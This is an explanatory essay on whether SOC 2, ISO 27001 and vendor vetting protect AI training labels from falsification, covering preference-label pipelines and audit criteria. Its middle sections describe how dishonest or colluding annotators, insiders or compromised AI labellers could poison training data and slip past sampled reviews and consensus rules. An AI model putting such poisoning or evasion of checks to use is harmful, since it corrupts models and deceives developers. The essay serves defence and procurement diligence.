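# Whether SOC 2, ISO 27001 and vendor risk questionnaires protect the integrity of AI training labels

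## Training labels, data vendors and the two meanings of integrity

A training label is a judgement that an AI developer uses to teach a model: the category of an image, a well-written answer for the model to imitate, a preference between two answers, or a grade. The judgement may come from a person or from another model. Developers buy labels in bulk from data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage the annotators who produce the labels. Before signing a contract, the buyer usually checks the vendor's security. It asks for a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's opinion on the vendor's controls, or a certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It also sends the vendor a questionnaire.

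Customers of payroll firms and cloud hosts also rely on SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and vendor risk questionnaires. Unlike those suppliers, a data vendor makes the material that its customer's product learns from. If someone at the vendor falsifies labels, the model learns from them, and a small number of false examples can be enough to damage it. Whether these documents offer any protection against this depends partly on the meaning of "integrity", which security specialists use in two senses.

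### What buyers order

For a long time, outsourcing data work meant paying people to tag pictures and text, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature from the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Vendors still sell these tags. Chatbots also created a market for demonstrations, in which an annotator writes the answer the model should have given, and preference comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers and records which is better.

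Data vendors increasingly sell grades. An annotator can grade an answer directly or write the rules that other people and programs will use to grade thousands of answers later. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese version of a Verge and New York Magazine feature, follows Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who joined a Mercor project where several hundred people were writing such rules. They invented requests that a user might make, wrote an ideal response to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers called the buyer "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training.

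Model makers now also order complete practice environments, with tasks for the model to attempt and "verifiers", programs that decide whether it succeeded. 虎嗅网 reports prices in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a full recording of a piece of office work. Verifiers deserve particular care from buyers because somebody writes the scoring rule once and the program applies it to every attempt. An error in the rule keeps producing wrong grades for as long as the buyer trains on it.

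### The life of a preference label

Developers publish little about how they obtain labels. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what they disclose, found nothing about how Google trained or screened the annotators for its Gemini models, and no figure for the volume of preference data. NVIDIA has been more open, releasing several datasets along with the procedures behind them, so an outsider can trace how a label was produced from start to finish.

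*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA researchers collected training labels. To design the tasks, they took requests that real people had typed to chatbots and had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. They wrote guidelines explaining what makes an answer good and which tasks to skip, such as those containing personal data or asking for medical advice. Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, scientific and coding tasks, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied them for tasks in 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part.

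The annotator reads the conversation and both answers, then enters a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, but a separate code marks a pair in which neither answer is valid. The annotator also justifies the rating in a sentence or two. Annotators may search the web but may not use an AI model. Three to five annotators judge each pair independently.

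The next step is review. Scale AI gave every annotation in an earlier NVIDIA dataset of ratings at least two human reviews on top of automated checks (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). It also threw out the work of annotators whom it considered "untrusted" or who repeatedly disagreed with the others. Together, Scale AI and NVIDIA discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on how helpful an answer was, measured on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after a last round of filtering.

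Few projects can afford that much review. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project to mark personal information in text, in which reviewers looked at only 10 to 15% of production labels because of cost and volume. A cheaper check is the gold question, a task with a known answer mixed in with the ordinary work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes gold questions in a standard annotation pipeline, where managers flag any annotator whose accuracy on them falls below a threshold. They are less suited to preference data, which has no ground-truth answer for each item (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). Managers can plant only comparisons that have an obvious winner.

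The consensus step combines several annotators' scores into one label. NVIDIA's researchers did this themselves for HelpSteer3-Preference. They kept the three scores closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. If five annotators enter 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the rule keeps 2, 2 and 1, whose average of 1.67 rounds to 2, and the dataset records that the second answer is better. The researchers dropped a pair of answers if its three closest scores lay more than two points apart, or if any annotator had called both answers invalid, which left 40,476 pairs. A buyer who receives the individual scores, as NVIDIA did, can examine much more than one who receives only the final label.

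Training is the last step. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual sequence for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method for training chatbots on preferences. The developer uses the labels to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how well people would rate an answer, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the preferences directly.

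### How a buyer vets the vendor

A buyer's security or procurement staff usually first place the vendor in a risk tier, based on how sensitive the data is and how much the buyer will depend on the service. Vendors in higher tiers get closer scrutiny. The staff then collect the vendor's SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate. Vendors expect this request. The labelling company SuperAnnotate, for example, offers both documents through its Trust Center, a web page for customers doing such reviews.

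Next, the buyer sends the vendor a questionnaire. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a generic set of questions for suppliers, advises buyers to insist on written answers before signing, and its first item is the latest SOC 2 report. Twine's *Outsource Data Labeling Vendor Selection* suggests asking how the vendor stores and transmits data, who can access it, which certificates the vendor holds and whether it will sign a non-disclosure agreement. The buyer then writes the acceptable answers into the contract as obligations.

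Most of this concerns material the buyer hands over. Labelbox's *protect your ai how to choose a secure labeling partner* tells buyers that the most important question is always "how are they going to secure my data?" That data is the images, documents and prompts the buyer sends to the vendor, which sends labels back. Digital Divide Data, itself a vendor, looks beyond certificates and asks whether security controls reach the annotation workspace and the individual worker. But its guide covers annotator training and agreement under a separate heading from security, and Twine also lists its quality questions separately. A deliberately falsified label is a quality problem with a security cause, so with the work divided like this, the security and quality reviewers could easily both fail to ask about it.

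These guides come mostly from labelling companies. They are decent evidence of what vendors expect buyers to ask, but weaker evidence of what the largest AI developers ask in private.

### Two meanings of integrity

Information security has three traditional aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data, availability means that they can reach it when they need it, and integrity means, roughly, that the data is right. According to Vanderburg's *The missing leg*, attackers breach confidentiality by stealing data, integrity by manipulating it, and availability by deleting it or taking down the systems that hold it. The data breach at Mercor was a failure of confidentiality. Vanderburg adds that most attacks have aimed at confidentiality or availability, so defences and security training have concentrated on those two.

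Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity* (2025), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, distinguishes two meanings of data integrity. In the narrow sense, data has integrity if nobody has tampered with it in storage or in transit. In the broad sense, it must also have been accurate from the time it was collected, so an innocent mistake is an integrity failure too. The Living Library's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* adds to the broad sense that data should come from a trustworthy source.

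Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's essay, rejected the broad sense and argued that integrity means only that data gets from one point to another unchanged. On this view, false data that arrives unchanged has kept its integrity, and whether it was true to begin with is a separate problem. Robinson may well be right about traditional usage, but a buyer needs labels that were correct to begin with and have not been changed since, and the techniques that secure one of these properties do little for the other.

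An annotator might compare two pieces of code for a login page. The first scrambles users' passwords before storing them, and the second saves them as readable text, which any competent programmer would reject. The annotator knows this but still enters a 3, meaning that the second is much better. The vendor's system saves the 3 with a checksum, a short code computed from the record that would no longer match if anyone altered it. When the buyer receives the file weeks later, the checksum matches because the record hasn't changed, and the access log shows an authorised user working at a normal hour. Neither check detects that the rating was false when the annotator entered it.

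It is easy to say what a "true" label is for code with a security hole, but harder when the question is which of two stories is more engaging. Coyne distinguishes three roles that an annotator might play. Annotators may stand in for the developer's staff, in which case a good label is the one the staff would have given. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what the public thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the people whom the system will affect, in which case an unusual label is as valid as any other. In all three roles, the annotator sincerely does what the instructions ask. Label integrity therefore means that the delivered labels are the honest judgements the buyer's instructions called for, and that nobody has changed them since. A checksum cannot verify that the judgements were honest, because honesty depends on the annotator's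 state of mind.

### Five cases, and honest error

A false label is one that somebody makes or changes on purpose to corrupt training. False labels can get into a delivery in five main ways.

1. An outside intruder breaks into the vendor's systems and alters stored labels.
2. An administrator at the vendor changes labels after review. *Quality Assured* (2024), a study of companies that annotate images for AI, shows how ordinary the necessary access is. At all of the companies, quality reviewers could edit an annotator's submitted work until it satisfied them, and then send it on for delivery.
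3. One annotator with a valid account enters false labels, as in the password example.
4. A group of annotators, or a whole subcontractor, does so in concert. Under a consensus rule like NVIDIA's, three colluders who all enter 2 would outvote two honest colleagues who enter −2, and the rule would discard the honest votes as outliers.
5. A compromised labelling tool or AI labeller produces the false labels.

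Case 5 is broader than it would have been a few years ago, because models now do much of the labelling. In *NightIQA* (2026), a project on the quality of night-time photographs, four commercial models filled in the answers wherever at least three of them agreed. Human annotators then corrected the entries, and a second audit covered a random 10%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline whose second stage selects preference data at scale with no further human supervision. People who check a machine's suggestions also tend to accept them, which is known as automation bias. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) tries to counter it by making reviewers choose a label themselves instead of approving the one an AI judge proposes.

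Cases 1 and 2 breach integrity in the narrow sense because they alter a record after entry. In cases 3 and 4, the record stays exactly as the annotator left it. In case 5, a corrupted tool might rewrite stored labels, which would also be a breach in the narrow sense, or it might record a 3 when the annotator clicked −3. If it records the wrong label at entry, the database has never held any other value, so a check that starts at the database will find nothing wrong.

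It is hard to say how likely the insider cases are. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies attacks through preference data, states that its threat model assumes an attacker has access to the annotation workforce and that its researchers could not verify this assumption.

Any such attack would occur in data that already contains many honest errors. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) separates deliberate corruption from the noise that arises because the task is difficult, experts are scarce and annotators differ systematically. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion. After removing the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, the researchers found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

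Honest errors can also skew in the same direction across all of a vendor's labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators mostly gave strong ratings, near −2 or 2, while Translated's ratings clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more strongly, or that the multilingual tasks were easier and the answers closer in quality. Agreement between annotators was high at both vendors, so it did not reveal the difference.

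Some bad labels fall between error and attack. An annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answer to save time withholds the honest judgement the buyer paid for, but isn't trying to make the model learn something false. 虎嗅网 relays reports of a commercial version, in which experts lend their names to machine-made data. This breaks label integrity even though the labels are not strictly false. Unlike a careless or lazy annotator, an attacker chooses which items to get wrong and in which direction. On any single item, though, the result can be the same wrong number from the same authorised account.

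## What a SOC 2 report tests

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant judges the vendor's controls against the Trust Services Criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sorts the criteria into the five categories in its title. None of them mentions training labels. Whether a report on a data vendor covers label integrity depends largely on what the vendor has promised and which categories it has chosen.

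Under each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, which are characteristics that a good control might have. It updated these in 2022 to address newer technological threats but left the criteria unchanged, according to the accounting firm EY (2022). A vendor does not have to address every point of focus. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the vendor and the auditor should instead determine whether the vendor's controls materially meet the criteria.

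### From the vendor's promises to the auditor's opinion

The vendor's management first describes the system that the auditor will examine. In these examinations, a system includes people and procedures as well as software and data, so a labelling company's annotators, reviewers and written guidelines can all be part of it. But management also sets the system's boundaries. A vendor that sells both annotation software and the labour of annotators could describe only the software, and the auditor would then have no reason to look at how people do the labelling.

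The description also sets out the vendor's main commitments to customers, which usually come from contracts, service agreements and public statements. These commitments matter because many of the criteria end with the words "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 examination the objectives are to keep the commitments and to make the system work as they require. Suppose one labelling company promises encryption and 99.9% uptime, while another promises the same and also that experts who recheck its labels will find no more than 2% wrong. The auditor judges each company against its own promises, so the first can earn a clean report without any controls for label accuracy.

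Management next chooses the categories. Security uses only the 33 common criteria, numbered CC1.1 to CC9.2, which cover subjects such as risk assessment, access and monitoring. Each of the other four categories adds its own criteria to these. The auditor normally applies all the criteria in the chosen categories except those irrelevant to the service.

In a type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor assesses whether the vendor's description of its system is fair and whether its controls would be adequate if they worked as designed. In a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, commonly between three months and a year. Only the type 2 report details the tests and their results. A vendor that introduced label review last week could include it in a type 1 report, but would have to run it for months before an auditor could confirm in a type 2 report that it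 worked. Some vendors also publish a SOC 3 report, which contains the auditor's opinion but not the list of tests. It is of little use to a buyer of labels, who needs the list to find out whether anyone tested a control over labelling.

To test a control, the auditor may question staff, watch them work, inspect records or repeat the procedure independently. Many controls operate hundreds of times a year, so the auditor takes a sample. For example, a vendor might say it closes an annotator's account within one working day of the annotator leaving. The auditor gets a list of the 400 people who left during the year, picks 40 and compares the date each person left with the date their account closed. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the auditor records two exceptions out of 40, and management usually adds an explanation.

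An auditor can still give a clean opinion after finding an exception if the vendor met the criterion anyway, perhaps because a quarterly review of accounts caught the two that staff had missed. If the failures are serious enough, the auditor issues a qualified opinion, which names the part of the system that fell short, or in the worst case an adverse one. A report with a clean opinion can therefore list several pages of exceptions, which a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss.

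Even a clean type 2 opinion offers only reasonable assurance about a company's controls. The AICPA notes that auditors generally do not use the Trust Services Criteria to report on whether a company has complied with its contracts. If a vendor promised an error rate of 2%, the auditor examines the procedures meant to achieve it, not the actual rate in last month's delivery. There are also doubts about how thoroughly some auditors do this work.

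### What the auditor leaves to subcontractors and buyers

Most data vendors rent computing from a cloud host, and some hire local firms to recruit and supervise annotators. A vendor's management can cover these subcontractors in a SOC 2 report in two ways. Under the inclusive method, management adds the subcontractor's controls to the description, and the auditor tests them along with the vendor's own. Under the carve-out method, management describes the service the subcontractor provides and the kinds of controls it assumes the subcontractor has, and the auditor does not test those controls.

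Carving out a large cloud host does little harm, because the buyer can read the host's own SOC 2 report. It is much more serious to carve out a labelling subcontractor, since the labels originate there. The auditor might then examine the vendor's login system, project database and head office, but not the company whose staff decide which of two answers is better.

The auditor still looks at how the vendor supervises the subcontractor. Criterion CC9.2 requires a company to assess and manage the risks from its vendors and business partners. The points of focus suggest written specifications for the work, regular performance assessments, and attention to the subcontractor's own suppliers. A careful vendor could meet this criterion by sending trial tasks to each subcontractor and comparing the answers with those of its own experts. A less careful vendor could just file the subcontractor's SOC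 2 report each year, leaving the buyer with the same questions about a company it has no contract with.

Freelancers are easier to include in the examination. If the vendor recruits them directly and controls their accounts, they count among the people in its system, and the criteria on background checks, training and access apply to them much as they do to employees.

The description usually lists complementary user entity controls, which are things the customer must do for the vendor's own controls to work. Typically, the customer must tell the vendor when a member of the customer's staff no longer needs access. A labelling company could reasonably add that the customer is responsible for checking labels on delivery. The auditor does not check whether customers do any of this. A customer that sees a clean opinion might therefore assume it doesn't need to inspect its labels, even though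 the opinion could depend on the assumption that it does.

### The common criteria that touch labelling

Every SOC 2 report on security includes the common criteria, several of which could apply directly to false labels. CC3.3, for example, requires a company to consider the potential for fraud when it assesses its risks. The points of focus in the AICPA's 2020 edition include incentives and pressures, opportunities to alter records, and how staff might justify misconduct to themselves. A vendor that applied these to its annotators might conclude that an annotator paid by the item has a reason to rush, and that a competitor or a foreign government could have a reason to pay the same annotator to submit false labels. But the vendor might instead consider only risks such as fake invoices and stolen laptops. The auditor would want to see that the vendor had assessed fraud risk, but probably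 wouldn't insist that the assessment mention labels.

The CC6 criteria on access require the vendor to register users before giving them accounts, remove the accounts when people leave, and keep outsiders out. CC6.3 also requires it to consider least privilege, meaning that people get only the access their work requires, and segregation of duties, meaning that no one person controls every step of a sensitive task. Both principles are relevant to label integrity because *Quality Assured* found that reviewers could edit an annotator's submitted work at all of the companies it studied. A vendor could remove that access and have reviewers send doubtful labels back with a comment, or it could let them edit but keep the original rating beside the new one. The criterion leaves the choice to the vendor, which may well argue that editing labels is the reviewers' job.

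Monitoring falls under CC7. A point of focus under CC7.1 suggests using software that raises an alarm when somebody alters important files, such as system or content files, without permission. A vendor that treated finished batches of labels as content files would have a useful defence against tampering. CC7.2 requires the vendor to monitor for anomalies that may be signs of malicious acts or errors. Security teams usually look for anomalies like logins from two countries within an hour or sudden large downloads. A dishonest annotator who logs in from home and completes the usual number of tasks produces neither. The vendor would have to monitor the ratings themselves to notice this person. CC7.2 leaves room for this because it does not limit the kinds of anomaly, but an auditor can accept a programme in which the vendor monitors only servers and accounts.

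CC8.1 requires the vendor to authorise, document, test and approve changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". Taken literally, "data" includes labels, so someone should authorise and record any change to a label after submission. But the points of focus are mostly written for software releases, with steps for developing, testing and deploying a change, and a vendor would find it hard to apply these steps to every corrected label. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* draws a simpler principle from the 2022 revision, that no one should approve or test their own work. If a vendor applied this to labels, a reviewer who rewrote a rating could not also release it for delivery.

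All of these criteria leave much of the choice of controls to the vendor. A vendor worried about false labels can build suitable controls under CC3.3, CC6.3, CC7.2 and CC8.1 and have an auditor test them, but another vendor can meet the same criteria with ordinary office security. Both will receive security reports with the same title, and a buyer can tell the reports apart only by reading the list of tests.

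### Processing integrity and the definition of a label

The processing integrity category is much more relevant to label quality. The AICPA defines it as processing that is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. The category adds five criteria to the common criteria.

Under PI1.1, the vendor must obtain and communicate good information about what its processing is for, including definitions of the data. Under the criterion's main point of focus, a company that supplies data as part of its service should tell users what population the data covers, what each field means, where the data came from, when it was observed, and which factors determined what was included. It should also state the accuracy and uncertainty of each measurement, with a confidence interval if there is one.

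A description of a label set's population, fields, sources and accuracy comes closer to what a buyer of labels needs than most documents in ordinary vendor vetting. For a set of preference labels, the population might be 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers to real users' requests, and the field a rating from −3 to 3. The source might be three annotators per pair, with a note of which subcontractor employed them and whether a model suggested the rating. To measure accuracy, the vendor might have independent experts judge a random 1,000 of the labels again. If the experts reject 40, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. The vendor could fit all of this on one page and send it with each delivery.

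An error rate is a limited defence against an attacker because it is an average. If someone falsifies only the ratings that concern password storage, and those make up one label in a thousand, the overall rate will hardly change. Measuring an error rate also requires an agreed standard of correctness, which many preference labels lack. Still, a vendor that measures its error rate has a baseline that might reveal a bad month or a bad subcontractor.

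The next two criteria, PI1.2 and PI1.3, cover inputs and processing. Under PI1.2, the vendor defines what a valid input looks like and checks what comes in against that definition, so its software might reject a rating of 7 or a missing justification. One of the points of focus in PI1.3 is that the company detects errors in production and corrects them promptly. If a vendor wants its auditor to test label checks such as second reviews, gold questions and consensus rules, it would most likely put them under PI1.3.

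PI1.4 requires the vendor to deliver its output completely and accurately, and PI1.5 requires it to protect stored items from theft, corruption and destruction. For labels, that could mean a checksum on every batch, a record count by both sender and recipient, and a log of who opened the file. These controls protect integrity in the narrow sense of keeping the labels complete and unaltered.

Processing integrity is optional, and accountants commonly regard it as one of the less popular categories. The exact share of SOC 2 reports that include it is hard to establish, because companies provide the reports privately, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and no public register records which categories they cover. Vendors' marketing doesn't help much either, since a company can truthfully advertise "SOC 2 Type 2" when its report covers only security. A buyer should check the auditor's opinion,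 where the auditor has to name the categories covered.

### Whether a false label counts as unauthorised manipulation

A data vendor may include processing integrity in its SOC 2 report. The AICPA's criteria define this as systems doing their work free from error, delay, omission and "unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation". An annotator who knowingly prefers the login page with unprotected passwords has manipulated the result on purpose, so the manipulation is not inadvertent. It is less clear whether it is unauthorised.

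There is a decent argument that the annotator's manipulation was authorised. The glossary to the criteria defines authorisation as the process by which someone with the power to do so grants access privileges to a user. The annotator has an account, an assignment to the project and the right to enter any rating from −3 to 3. On this narrow reading, manipulation is unauthorised only if the person lacked permission to access the data. PI1.2, which treats inputs separately, gives the argument some support. If an annotator's rating is an input, the vendor only has to check it against defined requirements, and a dishonest 3 would pass because it is a whole number within the permitted range.

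On the broader reading, permission to use an account does not include permission to deliberately enter false data with it. A bank clerk may be allowed to make transfers but not to send a customer's money to a cousin. Several passages in the criteria favour this reading. The points of focus under CC7.2 include watching for "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel", which would make little sense if authorisation meant only access. The glossary's definition of a security event covers unauthorised use by insiders as well as unauthorised access. And because a system includes people, an annotator's judgement can be part of the processing instead of an input to it. A false label would then be a processing failure, and arguably an "error" even if it was not "unauthorized".

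The broader reading fits the text better, but it would change little in practice, because an auditor who accepts it still tests only the controls that the vendor has described. If the vendor has no control aimed at dishonest ratings, the auditor might object, but only if they see dishonest annotators as a significant risk to the vendor's commitments. That is unlikely if the commitments are about encryption and uptime.

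A buyer can remove some of the doubt by asking the vendor to commit in the contract that each label will be the annotator's honest judgement under the guidelines, and to treat any other label as unauthorised. The examination's objectives come from the vendor's commitments, so this would give the auditor something definite to test against, provided management includes the commitment in the system description.

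### A label review that passes the audit

A control over label quality can pass an audit while the buyer learns nothing about how good the labels are. A hypothetical vendor includes processing integrity in its SOC 2 audit and lists a control under which a second reviewer checks 10% of the labels in each batch before delivery. During the year it delivers 250 batches of 1,000 labels. The auditor picks 25 batches at random and asks for the review ticket for each. All 25 tickets exist, with a reviewer's name and a date before delivery, so the auditor reports no exceptions.

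This is fair evidence that the reviews took place. If the vendor had skipped the review for 50 of the 250 batches, a sample of 25 would almost certainly have included at least one of them. If it had skipped only 10, the chance would have been about two in three.

The result doesn't show how many labels were wrong. A ticket on which the reviewer corrected 30 of 100 labels passes the test just as a ticket with no corrections does, because the control requires only that someone carry out the review.

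If a dishonest annotator had slipped five false labels into every batch, the total over the year would have been 1,250, or 0.5% of all labels delivered. Reviewers checking 10% of labels would have seen about 125 of them. The other 1,125 or so would have reached the buyer even if the reviewers had recognised every false label they saw. In any single batch, the reviewer's sample would have had a 59% chance of containing none of the five.

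The control as written does not require anyone to keep a running count of each annotator's errors, and the auditor has no reason to ask for one. A vendor that kept such a count would probably investigate 125 corrections to one person's work.

The auditor could also judge some of the labels again, but for code or medical answers this would mean hiring specialists, and it would go beyond testing whether the vendor did what it described. Changing the control is easier. The vendor could describe a control in which a second reviewer labels a random 10% of each batch without seeing the first label. The vendor would hold back any batch in which the two reviewers disagree on more than 5% of items, and would report the disagreement rate to the buyer. The auditor would then check that the first label was hidden, recalculate the rate for 25 batches and look for any that should have been held back. This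 would add a modest amount of work, and the buyer would learn much more.

The AICPA's SOC for Supply Chain examination, created in 2020 for companies that produce, manufacture or distribute products, may suit data vendors better. Its glossary defines products to include intangible goods, so a set of labels could qualify. The auditor uses the same Trust Services Criteria as SOC 2, but the objectives are the company's commitments about the product, including any performance specification. Processing integrity then means that processing produces goods that meet the specification. If a buyer and a vendor agreed on a maximum error rate, meeting it would be a central concern of the examination. The auditor would still give an opinion on controls, and someone would still have to write a specification for the labels.

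### The five cases under SOC 2

The table applies SOC 2 to the five ways false labels can enter a delivery. It assumes a type 2 report that covers security and processing integrity, which is more than many buyers will receive.

| How the false labels arise | Controls an auditor would probably test | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An outside intruder alters stored labels | Logins and network defences (CC6), monitoring (CC7), protection of stored items (PI1.5) | Good, if the controls work |
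| 2. An administrator changes labels after review | Least privilege and separation of duties (CC6.3), approval of changes (CC8.1), protection of stored items (PI1.5) | Fair, if the controls extend to individual labels |
| 3. One annotator enters false labels | Background checks (CC1.4), fraud assessment (CC3.3), label review (PI1.3) | Weak, unless the vendor examines the ratings themselves |
| 4. A group or a subcontractor does so together | Supervision of subcontractors (CC9.2), label review (PI1.3) | Very weak if the subcontractor is carved out |
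| 5. A labelling tool or AI labeller produces them | Protection against malicious software (CC6.8), software changes (CC8.1), checks on processing (PI1.3) | Fair for the vendor's own software, weak for an outside model |

SOC 2 works best against intruders, because most of CC6 is meant to keep outsiders away from stored data. An intruder who steals an annotator's password and enters ratings through the normal screen is more difficult to detect, because this leaves the same records as a dishonest annotator would. Multi-factor authentication makes this attack harder, and auditors routinely test for this control.

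Protection against an administrator who alters labels depends on whether the vendor's separation of duties covers changes to individual labels. Companies often apply it to software and payments first. If the same administrator can also edit the log of changes, the log is poor evidence, and a buyer should find out whether the vendor keeps a copy that the administrator cannot edit or delete.

Much of what SOC 2 offers for annotators happens before they start work, when the vendor checks their backgrounds, trains them and has them accept a code of conduct. These steps may discourage some people, but someone with a clean record can pass every check and then enter false ratings. Separation of duties is also ineffective when several annotators collude, because it relies on the second person being independent of the first. If one subcontractor supplies both the annotators and their reviewers, both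 roles are under the same management.

The SOC 2 criteria date from 2017 and don't fit AI labellers neatly. If the vendor trains its own labelling model, a new version is a software change, which the vendor should test and approve under CC8.1. If the vendor rents a model, the provider may update it without the change going through the vendor's approval process. Management will probably also carve the provider out of the report. The vendor could detect a sudden change in the model's ratings by having it label the same test items every week, and could offer this check to its auditor as a control under PI1.3.

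### The changes proposed in 2026

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would reorganise the criteria, merge overlapping ones, remove some and add requirements in areas that need more attention. The draft also adds points of focus on AI, two of which bear on labels. One covers data poisoning, the corruption of training data to make a model misbehave, and the other covers the management of training data. The rest cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions.

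The AICPA is taking comments on the draft until January 15, 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after December 31, 2027, although vendors could adopt them sooner. If a vendor waits for the deadline and its examination covers all of 2028, buyers may not get a report under the new criteria until early 2029.

If points of focus, including those on data poisoning and training data, remain optional under the revised criteria, a data vendor could have no controls against poisoning and still receive a clean opinion, as long as its other controls satisfied the criterion. Only a new requirement in the criteria themselves would bind every vendor that chose the category.

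Points of focus may have more influence in practice than the rule suggests. Wolf & Company wrote that the 2022 revision introduced "new control requirements", although it had changed only points of focus. EY was more cautious and encouraged companies to consider whether their controls needed changing. Auditors build checklists from the AICPA's text, and it is easier for a vendor to add a control than to explain to an auditor why it lacks one. A point of focus on poisoning would at least give the auditor a reason to ask a labelling company about it, and give the buyer a recognised text to quote when asking what the vendor does about it.

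How much the final wording helps buyers will depend largely on whose training data it covers. A vendor could read it as covering only the data behind models that the vendor runs itself, such as a model that suggests labels to annotators. If the vendor's product is training data, that reading would leave out nearly everything the buyer cares about. Data vendors and their customers could use the comment period to ask the AICPA to include data that a company produces for other people's models.

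Until the revision takes effect, auditors have to decide for themselves how AI fits into an examination based on the existing criteria, so two auditors could ask the same labelling company for quite different evidence. The accounting firm KPMG is offering training on when AI is relevant to an examination and how it may affect risk assessments, system descriptions and controls.

The AICPA opened a second consultation in November (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It concerns the description criteria, which govern what management must include when it describes its system. This could be the more useful of the two reforms for buyers of labels. They would look in the description to learn whether a vendor's annotators are inside the examined system, which subcontractors management has carved out, and how much of the labelling a model does.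 Requiring vendors to disclose these facts would give buyers a much better idea of what the auditor had examined, even if the vendors added no new controls.

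## What an ISO 27001 certificate tests

An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a working system for managing its information security risks. This information security management system (ISMS) consists of the company's policies, risk assessments, controls and regular reviews. An outside firm, called a certification body, audits the system and issues the certificate. Unlike a SOC 2 type 2 report, the certificate is usually a page or two long and doesn't describe the auditor's tests.

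The requirements are in ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the third edition of ISO/IEC 27001, still in force in December 2026. There is no 2026 edition, according to *ISO 27001* (2026), a guide by the security consultancy Bright Defense, although a 2024 amendment requires companies to consider whether climate change is relevant to them. Certificates under the 2013 edition had to end by October 31, 2025, so a vendor that still shows one has no current certification. In July 2026, ISO published a new edition of ISO/IEC 27000, a companion standard that gives an overview of the field. Certification bodies do not certify companies against it.

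### A scope the vendor chooses

The company decides which parts of its business the ISMS covers and documents that scope. When setting the scope, it must consider what customers and other interested parties require and how its work depends on that of other organisations. Within it, the company must meet every requirement in the main body of the standard.

A data vendor could limit the scope of its ISO 27001 certificate to its software, as it could with the system description in a SOC 2 report. If it defined the scope as "development and hosting of the annotation platform" at its head office, the auditor would have little reason to ask about 500 annotators at another site. A scope of "recruitment of annotators and production of labelled data" at both sites would include them. The vendor could tell customers it was ISO 27001 certified in either case.

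A certified company must not imply that its certificate covers activities or sites outside the certified scope, or that the certification body has certified a product or service. *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 27006:2020 + ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021), which the Philippine accreditation body uses to assess certification bodies, restates these rules. A vendor that advertised "ISO 27001-certified training data" would break them.

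### From a risk to a control

The vendor starts its risk assessment by deciding how to score risks and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies how information within the scope could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. It gives each risk an owner, estimates its likelihood and consequences, and ranks the risks. Companies usually record them in a table called a risk register.

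Next, the vendor decides what to do about each risk. It can stop the activity that causes the risk, reduce the likelihood or the harm, share the risk with someone else, such as an insurer, or knowingly accept it. To reduce a risk, the vendor chooses controls and compares them with Annex A, the standard's list of 93 possible controls, to check that it hasn't overlooked any it needs. It can leave out Annex A controls it doesn't need and add others of its own.

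Suppose a vendor worries that someone will steal an annotator's password. It scores the likelihood as 3 out of 5 and the consequences as 4 out of 5, and multiplies them to get a risk score of 12. Its limit for acceptable risk is 6, so it introduces multi-factor authentication, which falls under control 8.5. The likelihood drops to 1 and the risk score to 4, and the risk's owner accepts the remaining risk.

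The vendor records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. This document lists the controls the vendor considers necessary, explains why it included them and states whether it has implemented them. It also explains why the vendor left out any Annex A controls. It doesn't have to list the risks.

The vendor must also audit its own ISMS at planned intervals, using objective and impartial auditors, so the head of labelling shouldn't audit the labelling operation. Top management then reviews the ISMS, considering audit results, customer feedback and the state of the risks. If the vendor finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, it has to correct the problem, establish the cause and check for similar failures elsewhere. This could help after a buyer complains of falsified labels, because the vendor would have to search for more of them. But a vendor that recorded the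 complaint as a quality dispute might never start this process.

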